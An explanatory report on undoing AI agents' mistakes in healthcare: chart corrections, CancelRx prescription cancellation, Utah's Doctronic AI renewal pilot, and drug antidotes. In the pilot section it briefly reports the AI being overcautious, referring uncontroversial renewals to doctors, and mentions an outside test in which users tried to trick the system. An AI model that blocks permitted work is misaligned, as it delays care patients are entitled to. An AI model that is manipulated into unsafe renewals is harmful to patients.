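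To use this method for agents, a hospital would have to label agents' orders in the log and record who voided each one and when. It could then measure directly how long its staff take to catch agents' mistakes, at least those they catch. Spector and colleagues also suggest extending retract-and-reorder to cases where one clinician corrects another, such as a senior doctor replacing an intern's order. This extension would also cover a doctor replacing an agent's order if the researchers stopped excluding orders from computers.

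### Correcting a chart entry

Staff should not simply delete a wrong chart entry. Besides the version history described above, FHIR has an "entered in error" status, which HL7 says marks something that was created by accident and should be ignored. A separate status, "amended", can mark a revised entry that is still in use.

In *FHIR-28091*, a discussion among developers of the standard, Moehrke (2020) attributes this special handling to medical records law, patient safety, litigation and public health. Made-up test data has none of these constraints, so its owner can delete an entry without a trace if nothing outside the data set refers to it.

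Marking a wrong chart entry as a mistake is safer than deleting it, because the entry may be needed to explain later treatment. Suppose an agent files another patient's high blood sugar reading in Mr Evans's chart, and a doctor gives him insulin because of it. If the hospital later deletes the reading, the chart will show a dose of insulin for no apparent reason, and the next doctor won't be able to work out why Mr Evans's blood sugar fell.

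The mark works only if people and programs check for it. A program that reads the value but not the status will treat the false reading as true. Errors in free text are harder to mark because a status applies to a whole record, so one wrong sentence in a long note can't be marked on its own. If a doctor copies that sentence into another note, correcting the first note will not change the copy.

### How a wrong entry spreads

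In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied daily notes in one American intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of copied text in the notes of residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% to 56%. The researchers checked the copied passages in 173 residents' notes from 2022 against sources such as drug charts, laboratory results and scan reports. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). In 46% of the notes, some of the text came from another author. One note contained a statement, copied from two days earlier, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had since had two scans or X-rays.

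Copying may not have caused all of these errors. Most (320) were omissions, such as a plan that failed to mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Only the 58 out-of-date statements became more common as the share of copied text rose. A single reviewer checked the notes. The researchers didn't follow individual errors from one note to the next, so the study shows how often copied text is wrong but not how far a particular mistake spreads through later notes.

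Mistakes also get into bills. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, patients who had read their doctors' notes reported billing codes for conditions they said they didn't have, as well as errors that doctors had copied from older notes. Some said the doctor fixed the mistake quickly once they pointed it out, but others said staff ignored or derided them. Correcting the chart, even promptly, does not withdraw a claim that the insurer has already received, so the insurer may still have a diagnosis on record that the clinic has removed.

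A mistake in one institution's records can spread to others. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) warned that staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a drug for severe rheumatoid arthritis and a rare liver disease. On some systems, someone who searches the drug names for "penicill" sees only penicillamine. Other organisations can then receive the wrong allergy through shared records. NHS England found 315 such cases in three years of incident reports. Staff caught most of them before they did serious harm, but one nursing home patient died after being given penicillin because their GP's record listed the wrong drug.

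The alert gave health organisations a year, until 20 November 2026, to find and correct these entries. Finding them is fairly simple, because staff can run a report that lists everyone with a recorded penicillamine allergy. But staff can't automatically change every entry to penicillin, since a few of these patients really are allergic to penicillamine. Others may only have felt sick after taking penicillin, and recording a false penicillin allergy would lead clinicians to prescribe them less effective antibiotics. A clinician therefore has to review each case. If an AI agent made the same mistake in thousands of charts, the hospital might find the entries in an afternoon but could need months to review them.

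### Corrections that don't last

The best evidence on whether corrections last comes from penicillin allergy records. Around 6% of people have this allergy on their record, according to NHS England, but as many as 90–95% of the entries may be wrong. Clinicians can test a patient and remove a wrong entry, and researchers can then check whether it comes back.

An allergy entry removed from a chart often comes back. *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled following formal allergy assessment* (Monday, Goteti and colleagues, 2022) followed 81 patients for 8 to 16 months after a specialist nurse had removed their penicillin allergy entry. Staff put it back for 19 of them (23%), after a median of 94 days. Only one of the 19 had had a new reaction, and 18 of the 19 charts did not mention the earlier assessment. The allergy then appeared in a median of 17 further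 notes per patient. An AI system summarising such a chart might therefore find 17 notes that list the allergy and only one that records the assessment ruling it out.

A shared record system doesn't solve the problem. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, describes a study in which staff wrongly put the allergy back in the charts of 15 of 88 patients (17%) within a year, although the record system was integrated. Patients' own beliefs may partly explain this. In another study Xanthos describes, 23 of 351 patients still considered themselves allergic six months after a trial of testing. When a nurse asks such a patient about allergies, the patient may name penicillin, and the nurse will reasonably write it down.

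A correction made in a hospital doesn't always reach the patient's GP record. In *Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*, Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026) looked at 138 patients whose hospital had removed a penicillin allergy label that was also on their GP record. They found evidence that the hospital had told the GP about the change for 94 of these patients, and GP surgeries updated the record for 42 of those 94. The GP record was therefore corrected for only 30% of the 138 patients, in a programme whose purpose was to correct these records.

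In a small German study, *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital*, 13 family doctors answered a questionnaire about patients whose penicillin allergy labels had been removed. Only three said the hospital's discharge letter mentioned the change. Five said they had received no letter, and five said the letter left the change out. The researchers could confirm the omission in only one case, so the other doctors had probably not received or not read the letter. A hospital that sends a correction evidently also needs to know that the recipient has changed its record.

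Better communication with patients may help keep removed allergies from returning to the chart. The Medical Republic, a news outlet for doctors, reports on a clinic that updated the electronic record, counselled patients about the result and gave them a written summary and sometimes a wallet card. Within three months, staff had restored the allergy for only 17 of 322 patients (5.3%). But in the study by Monday and colleagues, about half of the restored entries came back after more than three months, so the clinic's final figure could be much higher.

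If an agent writes in charts, the hospital could make later corrections easier by recording every note, claim and outside organisation that receives an entry from it. Staff could then ask each recipient to confirm the change. The EHR's log can also show which colleagues opened the chart before the correction. Neither record would show what a GP's surgery did with the entry after receiving it, so it would be safer to keep an agent's new diagnoses out of bills and shared records until a clinician has confirmed them. New allergies are less clear-cut, because holding back a true one could let another doctor prescribe the drug. The hospital could instead share those at once, labelled as unconfirmed.

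## Can a prescription be recalled once it has reached the pharmacy?

A doctor can usually cancel a prescription until the patient collects the drug. In the United States, an electronic message called CancelRx can do this almost instantly if the pharmacy's software finds the right prescription. Once the patient has the drug, a cancellation only prevents refills, and someone has to contact the patient about the tablets they already have.

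In the Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Under the company's agreement with the state, doctors may eventually check only a small sample of the renewals, but the agreement contains no procedure for taking back a wrong renewal.

### How CancelRx works

When a doctor at a clinic stops a drug, they record the change in the clinic's EHR. The pharmacy has its own software, which may still show an active prescription with refills left. Before CancelRx, the clinic had to phone or fax the pharmacy, or add a note to the next prescription, and often did none of these. *CancelRx implementation* (Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2012 study in which pharmacies still dispensed up to 5% of the drugs prescribers had stopped. About a third of those cases carried a high risk of harm.

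CancelRx sends a cancellation along the same route as the original electronic prescription. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that introduced CancelRx in October 2017. When a doctor stops a drug, the EHR sends a CancelRx message unless the doctor opts out. Surescripts, a company that carries electronic prescriptions, passes the message to the pharmacy. The pharmacy's software looks for a prescription with the original's electronic identifier, deactivates it so that nobody can fill it again, and notifies the doctor.

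The software doesn't always find a matching prescription. Pharmacists at UW Health said this happened when a patient had moved the prescription to another pharmacy, or when it was more than five years old. A pharmacist then searches by hand and, if there is nothing to cancel, selects "No Match Found", which sends the doctor a message to follow up. If Surescripts can't deliver the cancellation, it alerts the clinic's staff, who have to contact the pharmacy. This improves on a fax because the clinic learns when a cancellation has failed. An AI agent that sends a CancelRx should wait for the confirmation before reporting success, just as it should with a hospital order.

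Matching by identifier also affects who can cancel a prescription. Suppose a family doctor stops a drug without knowing that an online service renewed it last week. The doctor's CancelRx would carry the identifier of the doctor's own prescription, so the software would probably deactivate that one and leave the renewal active. Unless a pharmacist noticed the renewal, only the online service could cancel it electronically.

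### How often cancellations get through

Watterson and colleagues measured the effect of CancelRx at UW Health with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with what happens afterwards. For each week in the year before CancelRx and the year after, they calculated what share of the drugs stopped by clinics also showed as stopped in the pharmacy's software within 72 hours. The main analysis covered 49,129 discontinuations of controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal restrictions, such as opioids and stimulants. They compared these with 354,690 discontinuations of other drugs.

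For controlled substances, the share of cancellations that got through rose by an estimated 77.7 percentage points when CancelRx arrived, and it stayed at the new level for the rest of the year. The estimate must be somewhat too high, because the statistical model doesn't cap the share at 100%. About 30% of cancellations were already getting through just before the change, so the share can't have risen by much more than 70 points. For other drugs, the estimated rise was 59 points from a similar starting level, which suggests a success rate of around 90%. That rate is more relevant to Utah, where the AI can't renew controlled substances, and it fits two other studies the researchers describe, in which CancelRx succeeded 92.4% and 93% of the time.

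Even at 93%, about one cancellation in 14 fails. The Wisconsin study also counted a cancellation as successful if it reached the pharmacy's records within three days, and many patients could have collected the drug by then. The study measured whether two computer systems agreed but didn't check whether patients went without a drug they shouldn't take. It had no comparison group of clinics without CancelRx, though it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden and lasting jump.

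In the workflow study by Watterson and colleagues, a researcher watched pharmacists at three UW Health pharmacies, in nine three-hour sessions before CancelRx was introduced, nine sessions three months after and nine more at nine months. Before CancelRx, the researcher saw 28 cases that involved a stopped drug. In 13 of them, the pharmacist learned during the session that the drug had been stopped. The clinic was the source in only three of those cases. The patient mentioned it in five, and the pharmacist worked it out from the patient's records in the other five.

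Three months after the change, the researcher saw 59 discontinuations, 48 of which arrived by CancelRx. Pharmacists had to match only four by hand. Six months later, the researcher saw 16, and ten arrived by CancelRx. These numbers are too small for a reliable failure rate, but they show that the software took over most of the routine work.

The pharmacists still complained about the messages. Many cancelled prescriptions nobody was going to collect, such as an old course of antibiotics or a prescription with no refills left, and one pharmacist called them "meaningless". Because the messages gave no reason for the cancellation, one pharmacist checked the patient's record every time, in case the doctor was only tidying the medication list before sending a new prescription. In over half of the CancelRx cases, the pharmacists didn't investigate further.

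That is reasonable for old antibiotics, but it would be a problem if an AI system had renewed a dangerous drug by mistake, because the cancellation would look like all the others. The software would deactivate the prescription, but if the pharmacy had already filled it, somebody would still have to take the bottle off the collection shelf. A clinic or company that needs to stop a dangerous prescription should ring the pharmacy as well as send a CancelRx.

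### Once the patient has the drug

Suppose Mr Foster has been taking apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day. Last week a hospital told him to stop because he had a bleeding stomach ulcer, but he misunderstood. On Monday at nine he asks an AI service for a renewal, and it sends the pharmacy a 90-day prescription. The pharmacy fills it at eleven, and he collects it at five.

Until eleven, a CancelRx fully restores the earlier state. Between eleven and five, a member of staff also has to find the bottle. After five, Mr Foster has 180 tablets at home. If a doctor reviews the renewal on Thursday afternoon and cancels it, the pharmacy won't give him any more, but the message doesn't go to him. Someone has to reach him and persuade him to stop taking tablets that a pharmacy gave him three days ago, and he has probably swallowed six of them by then.

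The undo window might be much shorter than eight hours. Watterson and colleagues recount an anecdote about patients who misuse controlled drugs. The patient asks the doctor to send the prescription to a different pharmacy while a friend waits at the first one to collect the drug as soon as it is ready. By the time the clinic rings to cancel the first prescription, the drug may already be gone. There is just as little time when an honest patient is waiting at the counter.

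### How the Utah pilot works

Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that temporarily waive particular state rules. Doctronic's renewal service opened in January 2026. It charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026), and offers a free video visit with a doctor to patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, signed text of October 2025) describes each step of a renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription and passes the case to a doctor if it finds one with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription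 for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The Surescripts check works only if the records are up to date. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that an old prescription may still look active in the dispensing data when a doctor has recently stopped the drug or changed its dose. A failed cancellation can therefore lead to a second mistake. If the hospital never managed to cancel Mr Foster's old prescription, the AI would find it still active, and only his own answers would suggest that anything had changed.

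The agreement provides for doctors to review the AI's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Whose renewals | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

In phase 1, a doctor must approve renewals before they go out, so a wrong renewal that the doctor catches needs no undoing. Renewals become AI-initiated actions only in phase 2. The agreement sets no deadline for reviews in that phase, but a review can help recall the drug only if it happens before the patient collects the drug. In phase 3, no doctor would look at 90–95% of renewals unless the AI, the patient or a pharmacist asked for a review.

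From phase 2, the pharmacist is the only professional certain to handle every renewal before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic has to label each renewal as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic doctor with a Utah licence. This referral is the best part of the pilot's undo path because it happens while the drug is still in the pharmacy. But Mr Foster's pharmacist might not know about his ulcer, and so would have no reason to question his renewal. The office also says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so pharmacists may give these renewals no more attention than any others.

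### Patients or drug groups?

Published accounts disagree about what the figure of 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, it is a number of patients, whatever drug they ask for. In January 2026, Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the contract has changed. Each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval.

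The new rule is much safer. Under the original wording, the first 250 patients might nearly all have asked for blood pressure or cholesterol tablets. The AI could then have started sending prescriptions for blood thinners by itself when doctors had hardly seen how it handled them. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, one of which consists of five blood thinners. If the new rule uses these classes, doctors must approve 250 renewals of those five drugs before the AI can send one alone.

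The office also removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, which reduced the list from 192 entries to 190.

### The missing recall procedure

Suppose a doctor in phase 2 reviews a renewal from the day before and decides it was wrong. Under the agreement, the doctor's disagreement counts towards a benchmark and goes into Doctronic's monthly report to the state. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to cancel the prescription, ring the pharmacy or warn the patient, and the contract changes listed in the office's FAQ don't add that duty.

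Doctronic's doctors might well do all of this anyway. The pilot's web page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says they will follow up with individual patients "as needed". Every prescription also carries a doctor's name, so someone has the authority to cancel it. But there is no deadline, and no named person is required to act.

The state can stop the system by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason. Its rules are stricter for newer pilots that let an AI start a treatment. In those pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors must again approve every case after it. These measures protect future patients but don't retrieve drugs that patients have already collected.

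A short amendment could fill the gap. It would set a deadline for phase 2 reviews, such as the end of the same day. A doctor who found a wrong renewal would have to send a CancelRx, ring the pharmacy and, if the drug had already left the pharmacy, ring the patient. They should also tell the patient's regular doctor, who may not know that the renewal exists. Telling the regular doctor is more important because the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from the usual duty of telehealth services to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

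Doctronic could also avoid many recalls by asking patients how many tablets they have left. Someone with a week's supply loses nothing if a doctor checks the renewal before it goes out the next morning. The AI would then need to send prescriptions immediately only for patients about to run out.

### Results so far

The fullest results come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published it on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Thirteen of the renewals that doctors reviewed raised safety concerns, and in those cases both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. The summary doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed, so we can't calculate an error rate.

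Most drug classes also appear to be far from phase 2, based on these numbers. If only renewals that the AI completed count towards the 250, at most two of the nine classes could have reached that number by the end of September.

Doctronic has said that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time and that there have been no adverse events. In the first five months, however, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's figures.

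A disagreement between a clinician and the AI is not always the AI's mistake. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. After about three months, the state's web page described the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. It also mentioned an outside test that found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

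At agreement rates of 91% to 97%, doctors would object to between 30 and 90 of every 1,000 renewals. In phase 1 they don't send those prescriptions, but in phase 2 the pharmacy would already have them, and someone would have to decide which were worth recalling and then try to reach the patients.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said the AI had so far been too cautious and often referred uncontroversial cases to doctors. For most drugs, too much caution is better than too little, because a doctor can approve a delayed renewal the next day but can't undo a dose the patient has already taken. The exception is a patient who is about to run out of a drug they need every day.

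The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a decision by the office. The service was apparently still open in mid-November, when Nonalgorithmic described it.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, cited blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

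The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal before it went out. That is a good answer for phase 1, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can remove that review. For phase 2, the state promised only that doctors would look at each prescription "soon after" the AI issued it.

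The American College of Physicians focused on the later phases in a letter to the board's chair, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless there is independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and fair.

Another objection is that no public document shows that the AI system can read a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes, as Jaiswal and colleagues note in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some drugs on the list need blood tests for safe use, including levothyroxine (for an underactive thyroid) and sacubitril-valsartan (for heart failure).

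The same gap could weaken the reviews. A reviewing doctor who has only the patient's answers and the Surescripts record may agree with the AI because both are missing the same blood test. Both would approve Mr Foster's apixaban if he didn't mention his ulcer. A high rate of agreement would then show that the AI reasons like a doctor with the same information, but not that its renewals are safe. The state could test this by giving some reviewers the patient's full record and comparing their decisions with the AI's.

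Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that nobody is clearly answerable for a wrong renewal. The company's terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages. The office was just as critical in its own May memo. It reported that the cap was $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and proposed that the cap no longer apply to renewals. The office's FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves. These rules could help patients recover money after an injury. They also give Doctronic a financial reason to recall a wrong renewal quickly, even though the agreement doesn't require it to.

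### The argument from access

The state's main reason for continuing the pilot is that many people struggle to get prescriptions renewed. According to the May memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, is also fairly favourable. It presents the pilot as a response to clinician shortages and cost, and credits it with meaningful safeguards such as the review of the first 250 patients.

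The memo adds that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If the state required Doctronic to obtain every patient's full record, it would hold the AI to a higher standard than these doctors and pharmacists.

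This is a fair point, but the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The office also accepts that a patient's history matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. As a compromise, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but let them refuse both. Requiring one or the other would have excluded some of the people the pilot is meant to help.

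The number of deaths is a poor guide to how many lives the pilot could save. People miss their medicines for many reasons, including side effects and forgetfulness, and faster renewals address only some of them. After about three months, the office itself said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Drug-by-drug conditions

The May memo also proposed stricter conditions for the drugs that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

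| Drug | Main concern | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for an irregular heartbeat | Effects on the heart's rhythm | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Bleeding | Questions about bleeding, other drugs and planned operations before each renewal, with any "yes" going to a doctor; a first supply of 30 days; current blood results on file; a doctor's visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
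| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | High blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands | No AI renewals of short courses with a falling dose; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Disturbed salt levels in the blood | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a doctor's visit at day 90 |

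The office's FAQ lists the removal of flecainide as a change to the contract but doesn't mention the other conditions, so it is unclear whether they are binding.

The conditions also undermine one of the memo's arguments. The office said that full health records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo it proposed blood tests for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone, all on the list.

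According to the FAQ, the office is more reluctant to test a use of AI when a mistake could cause harm that is more serious or harder to reverse. Some of the newer pilots fit this principle better than Doctronic's. In October 2026 Utah announced pilots that included acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The acne service can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and only to adults who aren't pregnant or breastfeeding. If it makes a mistake, the patient can usually stop applying the cream, whereas a major bleed from a blood thinner is far harder to put right.

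### Supply limits as containment

With a 30-day limit on each supply, Mr Foster would go home with 60 tablets of apixaban instead of 180. If nobody noticed the mistake, he would run out two months sooner.

A shorter first supply works best against harm that builds up slowly. If someone's thyroid tablets have become slightly too strong, a doctor could correct the dose before it does lasting damage. A shorter supply protects much less against sudden harm. Mr Foster's ulcer could start bleeding again in the first week, and 60 tablets would last him longer than that. For blood thinners, the screening questions and blood tests therefore matter more than the size of the first supply.

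A shorter supply also doesn't help much if the next renewal repeats the same check. Under the proposed conditions for blood thinners, the first supply lasts 30 days, but the first required visit to a doctor comes at about day 90. Before that visit, the AI could renew the drug after asking the same questions, and a patient who misunderstood them in the first month might well misunderstand them again in the second. The original agreement has a similar weakness, because it allows only a "limited number" of refills before the patient must see a clinician but doesn't give the number.

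Shorter supplies also have drawbacks. Three 30-day renewals cost a patient $12 in fees, compared with $4 for one 90-day renewal, and mean two more trips to the pharmacy. Each renewal is another chance to run out, and a patient who needs apixaban could have a stroke after missing several days of it. The state therefore shouldn't impose a 30-day limit on all 190 drugs. For a hay fever tablet such as loratadine, a 90-day supply is fine. For blood thinners, it would make sense to require the blood test and the doctor's visit before the second supply, because those checks could find the mistake.

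## What can be reversed once a treatment has reached the body?

Doctors can reverse the effects of a few drugs within minutes. Most other drugs have to wear off, and treatments such as surgery and radiotherapy change the body permanently. Suppose a doctor reaches Mr Foster on the Thursday afternoon and persuades him to stop the apixaban. He has already taken six tablets, and a cancellation message can't remove the drug from his blood. For the next day or two, he is safe only if his ulcer doesn't bleed again or a hospital can counter the drug if it does.

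### Four ways a drug's effect can end

The simplest is to wait while the liver and kidneys clear the drug.

Doctors can sometimes remove a drug before the body clears it. Activated charcoal soaks up many drugs in the gut, but the patient usually has to swallow it within about an hour of an overdose. Dialysis, which filters the blood through a machine, works well for lithium but removes very little apixaban, because most of it binds to blood proteins that the filter holds back.

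An antidote acts on the drug itself or on the place where the drug works. Protamine binds to heparin, an injected blood thinner, and neutralises it within about five minutes. Naloxone pushes opioids such as heroin off the receptors through which they slow breathing.

Otherwise, doctors can give a second treatment that counteracts the effect of the first. If a patient has had too much insulin, sugar brings the blood glucose back up. The insulin is still in the body, though, so the patient may need more sugar an hour later.

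Even the best antidote is only compensation, because it can't take back what the drug did before the antidote arrived.

### Waiting for a drug to wear off

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of it. If *T* is the half-life and *t* is the time since the patient stopped taking the drug, then

*fraction remaining = (1/2)^(t/T)*

Esmolol, a drug given by drip to slow the heart, has a half-life of about nine minutes. About 1% remains an hour after a nurse stops the drip, because an hour is about 6.7 half-lives. Amiodarone, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, has an average half-life of about 58 days after long-term use, so about 70% remains thirty days after treatment stops.

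| Drug | Half-life | Left after 1 hour | Left after 1 day | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmolol | 9 minutes | 1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Apixaban | 12 hours | 94% | 25% | Almost none |
| Amiodarone | 58 days | Almost all | 99% | 70% |

If an agent starts esmolol by mistake, stopping the drip works nearly as well as giving an antidote. If a patient has taken amiodarone by mistake for months, the drug will take about 290 days to fall to 3% of its level when the patient stops taking it. Mr Foster will still have a quarter of the apixaban in his body on Friday afternoon and about 6% on Saturday. If his body cleared the drug half as fast, a quarter would remain on Saturday.

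The formula assumes that the body clears the same fraction of the remaining drug every hour. After a large overdose of some drugs, such as phenytoin (for epilepsy), the liver can't work that fast, so the drug stays in the body longer than the formula predicts.

A drug's effect can also outlast the drug. Aspirin has a half-life of about 20 minutes, but it permanently disables platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. The body needs a week or more to replace them, so a patient may not be ready for surgery even if a blood test shows no aspirin.

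### What antidotes can do

Antidotes differ greatly in price. A full dose of andexanet alfa, the specific antidote to apixaban, costs about $50,000, according to *Anticoagulation Stewardship in the Era of Practice-Changing Evidence* (Aljabry and Alotaibi, 2026). Hospitals also use clotting-factor concentrate against apixaban. It is a mixture of the proteins that blood needs to clot, and it costs roughly a tenth as much.

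The naloxone prices below come from CalRx (2026), California's programme for cheaper medicines, and from its *Expanding access to life-saving naloxone for all Californians*. The UK figures are list prices, and hospitals may pay less. The idarucizumab and sugammadex prices come from the NHS drug dictionary, in NHSBSA's *Praxbind 2.5g/50ml solution for infusion vials (Boehringer Ingelheim Ltd) 2 vial* and *Sugammadex 200mg/2ml solution for injection vials (Tillomed Laboratories Ltd) 10 vial*. The 2021 cost of a course of andexanet comes from NICE's *Information about andexanet alfa*, and Unilexicon's *Andexanet alfa 200mg powder for solution for infusion vials* listed the same price per pack in June 2026.

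| Antidote | What it reverses | Speed | Its own risks | Price and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone | Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl | 2–3 minutes | Sudden withdrawal; can wear off before the opioid does | $19 for two nasal sprays for organisations in California, $22.50 for individuals; no prescription needed |
| Sugammadex | Rocuronium and vecuronium, which paralyse the muscles during surgery | About 3 minutes | Allergic reactions, a slow heartbeat | About £43 for a generic 200 mg vial in the UK; generics also on sale in the US |
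| Idarucizumab | Dabigatran, a blood thinner | Minutes | Clots, because the patient loses the blood thinner's protection | £2,400 for a full dose in the UK |
| Andexanet alfa | Apixaban and rivaroxaban | Minutes, but the whole drip takes about 2.5 hours | Clots, including strokes | About £15,000 a course in the UK; no longer on sale in the US |
| Clotting-factor concentrate | Warfarin; also offsets apixaban and rivaroxaban | About half an hour for warfarin; less certain for apixaban, which stays in the blood | Clots | About $5,000 a dose; standard in US hospitals |

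Sugammadex recently became easier to obtain in the US. B. Braun (2026) announced a generic version for sale there from 28 July, and Indian Pharma Post's *Lupin gets FDA nod for launch of Generic Sugammadex injection* (2026) reported a second generic a few days later.

Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, comes closest to a full undo. It is cheap and works fast, and a bystander can use the spray without a doctor's permission. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *CalRx drives down the cost of naloxone* (2025), California has tracked nearly 400,000 overdoses reversed through its distribution programme. But someone else has to notice the overdose quickly, because a person who has stopped breathing can't call for help and brain damage begins within minutes.

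An antidote can also wear off before the drug it counteracts. Injected naloxone has a half-life of about an hour, but methadone, a long-acting opioid, often has one of about a day. Four hours after the injection, about 6% of the naloxone would remain, compared with 89% of the methadone, and the patient could stop breathing again. In healthy volunteers given andexanet, the blood thinner's activity also rebounded once the drip ended, according to *Reversal of oral anticoagulation in patients with acute intracerebral hemorrhage*. If an AI agent gave too much of a long-acting drug, staff would therefore have to keep watching the patient even after the antidote seemed to have worked.

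### Does reversing the drug help the patient?

Andexanet, which counteracts the blood thinner apixaban, shows that an antidote can work very well on a blood test without clearly helping patients. Apixaban blocks factor Xa, a protein that helps blood clot. EMA's *Ondexxya*, a summary from the European Union's medicines agency, explains that andexanet acts as a decoy that apixaban attaches to, leaving the real factor Xa free to work. In healthy volunteers, andexanet cut apixaban's blocking activity by 92%, compared with 33% for a placebo.

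Andexanet's first results in bleeding patients also looked good. *Reversal and resumption of anticoagulants in patients with anticoagulant-associated intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that in a study of 352 patients, 82% had good or excellent control of their bleeding. But every patient received andexanet, so the study couldn't show how many would have stopped bleeding without it.

A randomised trial, ANNEXA-I, then compared andexanet with usual care in 530 patients who had bleeding in or around the brain and had recently taken apixaban or a similar drug. About half received andexanet. Of those given usual care, 85% received clotting-factor concentrate, according to *Reversal of Direct Oral Anticoagulants (DOACs) for Critical Bleeding or Urgent Procedures*. Andexanet reduced the blood thinner's activity by a median of 94.5%, against 26.9% with usual care. Aljabry and Alotaibi report that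 doctors controlled the bleeding in 67.0% of the andexanet group and 53.1% of the usual-care group. But 10.3% of the andexanet group developed clots, compared with 5.6% of the usual-care group.

After 30 days, 27.8% of the andexanet group had died, compared with 25.5% of the usual-care group. Among patients assessed for disability, 28.0% of the andexanet group and 31.0% of the usual-care group were alive and able to walk without help. These differences could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm, including to survival, partly because the organisers stopped it early once the bleeding results had met their target. Andexanet limits further bleeding but can't repair brain tissue that the blood has already damaged, and the extra clots probably cancelled some of the benefit.

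An older trial of 50 patients on warfarin had a similar result. *Hematoma expansion in intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that clotting-factor concentrate brought 67% of patients close to normal clotting within three hours, compared with 9% of those given plasma. Bleeds grew by 16.4 ml less in the concentrate group. Three months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they functioned, though the researchers hadn't designed the trial to detect a difference. Five of the eight deaths in the plasma group were related to a growing bleed, compared with none of the five in the concentrate group, so faster reversal may still have helped.

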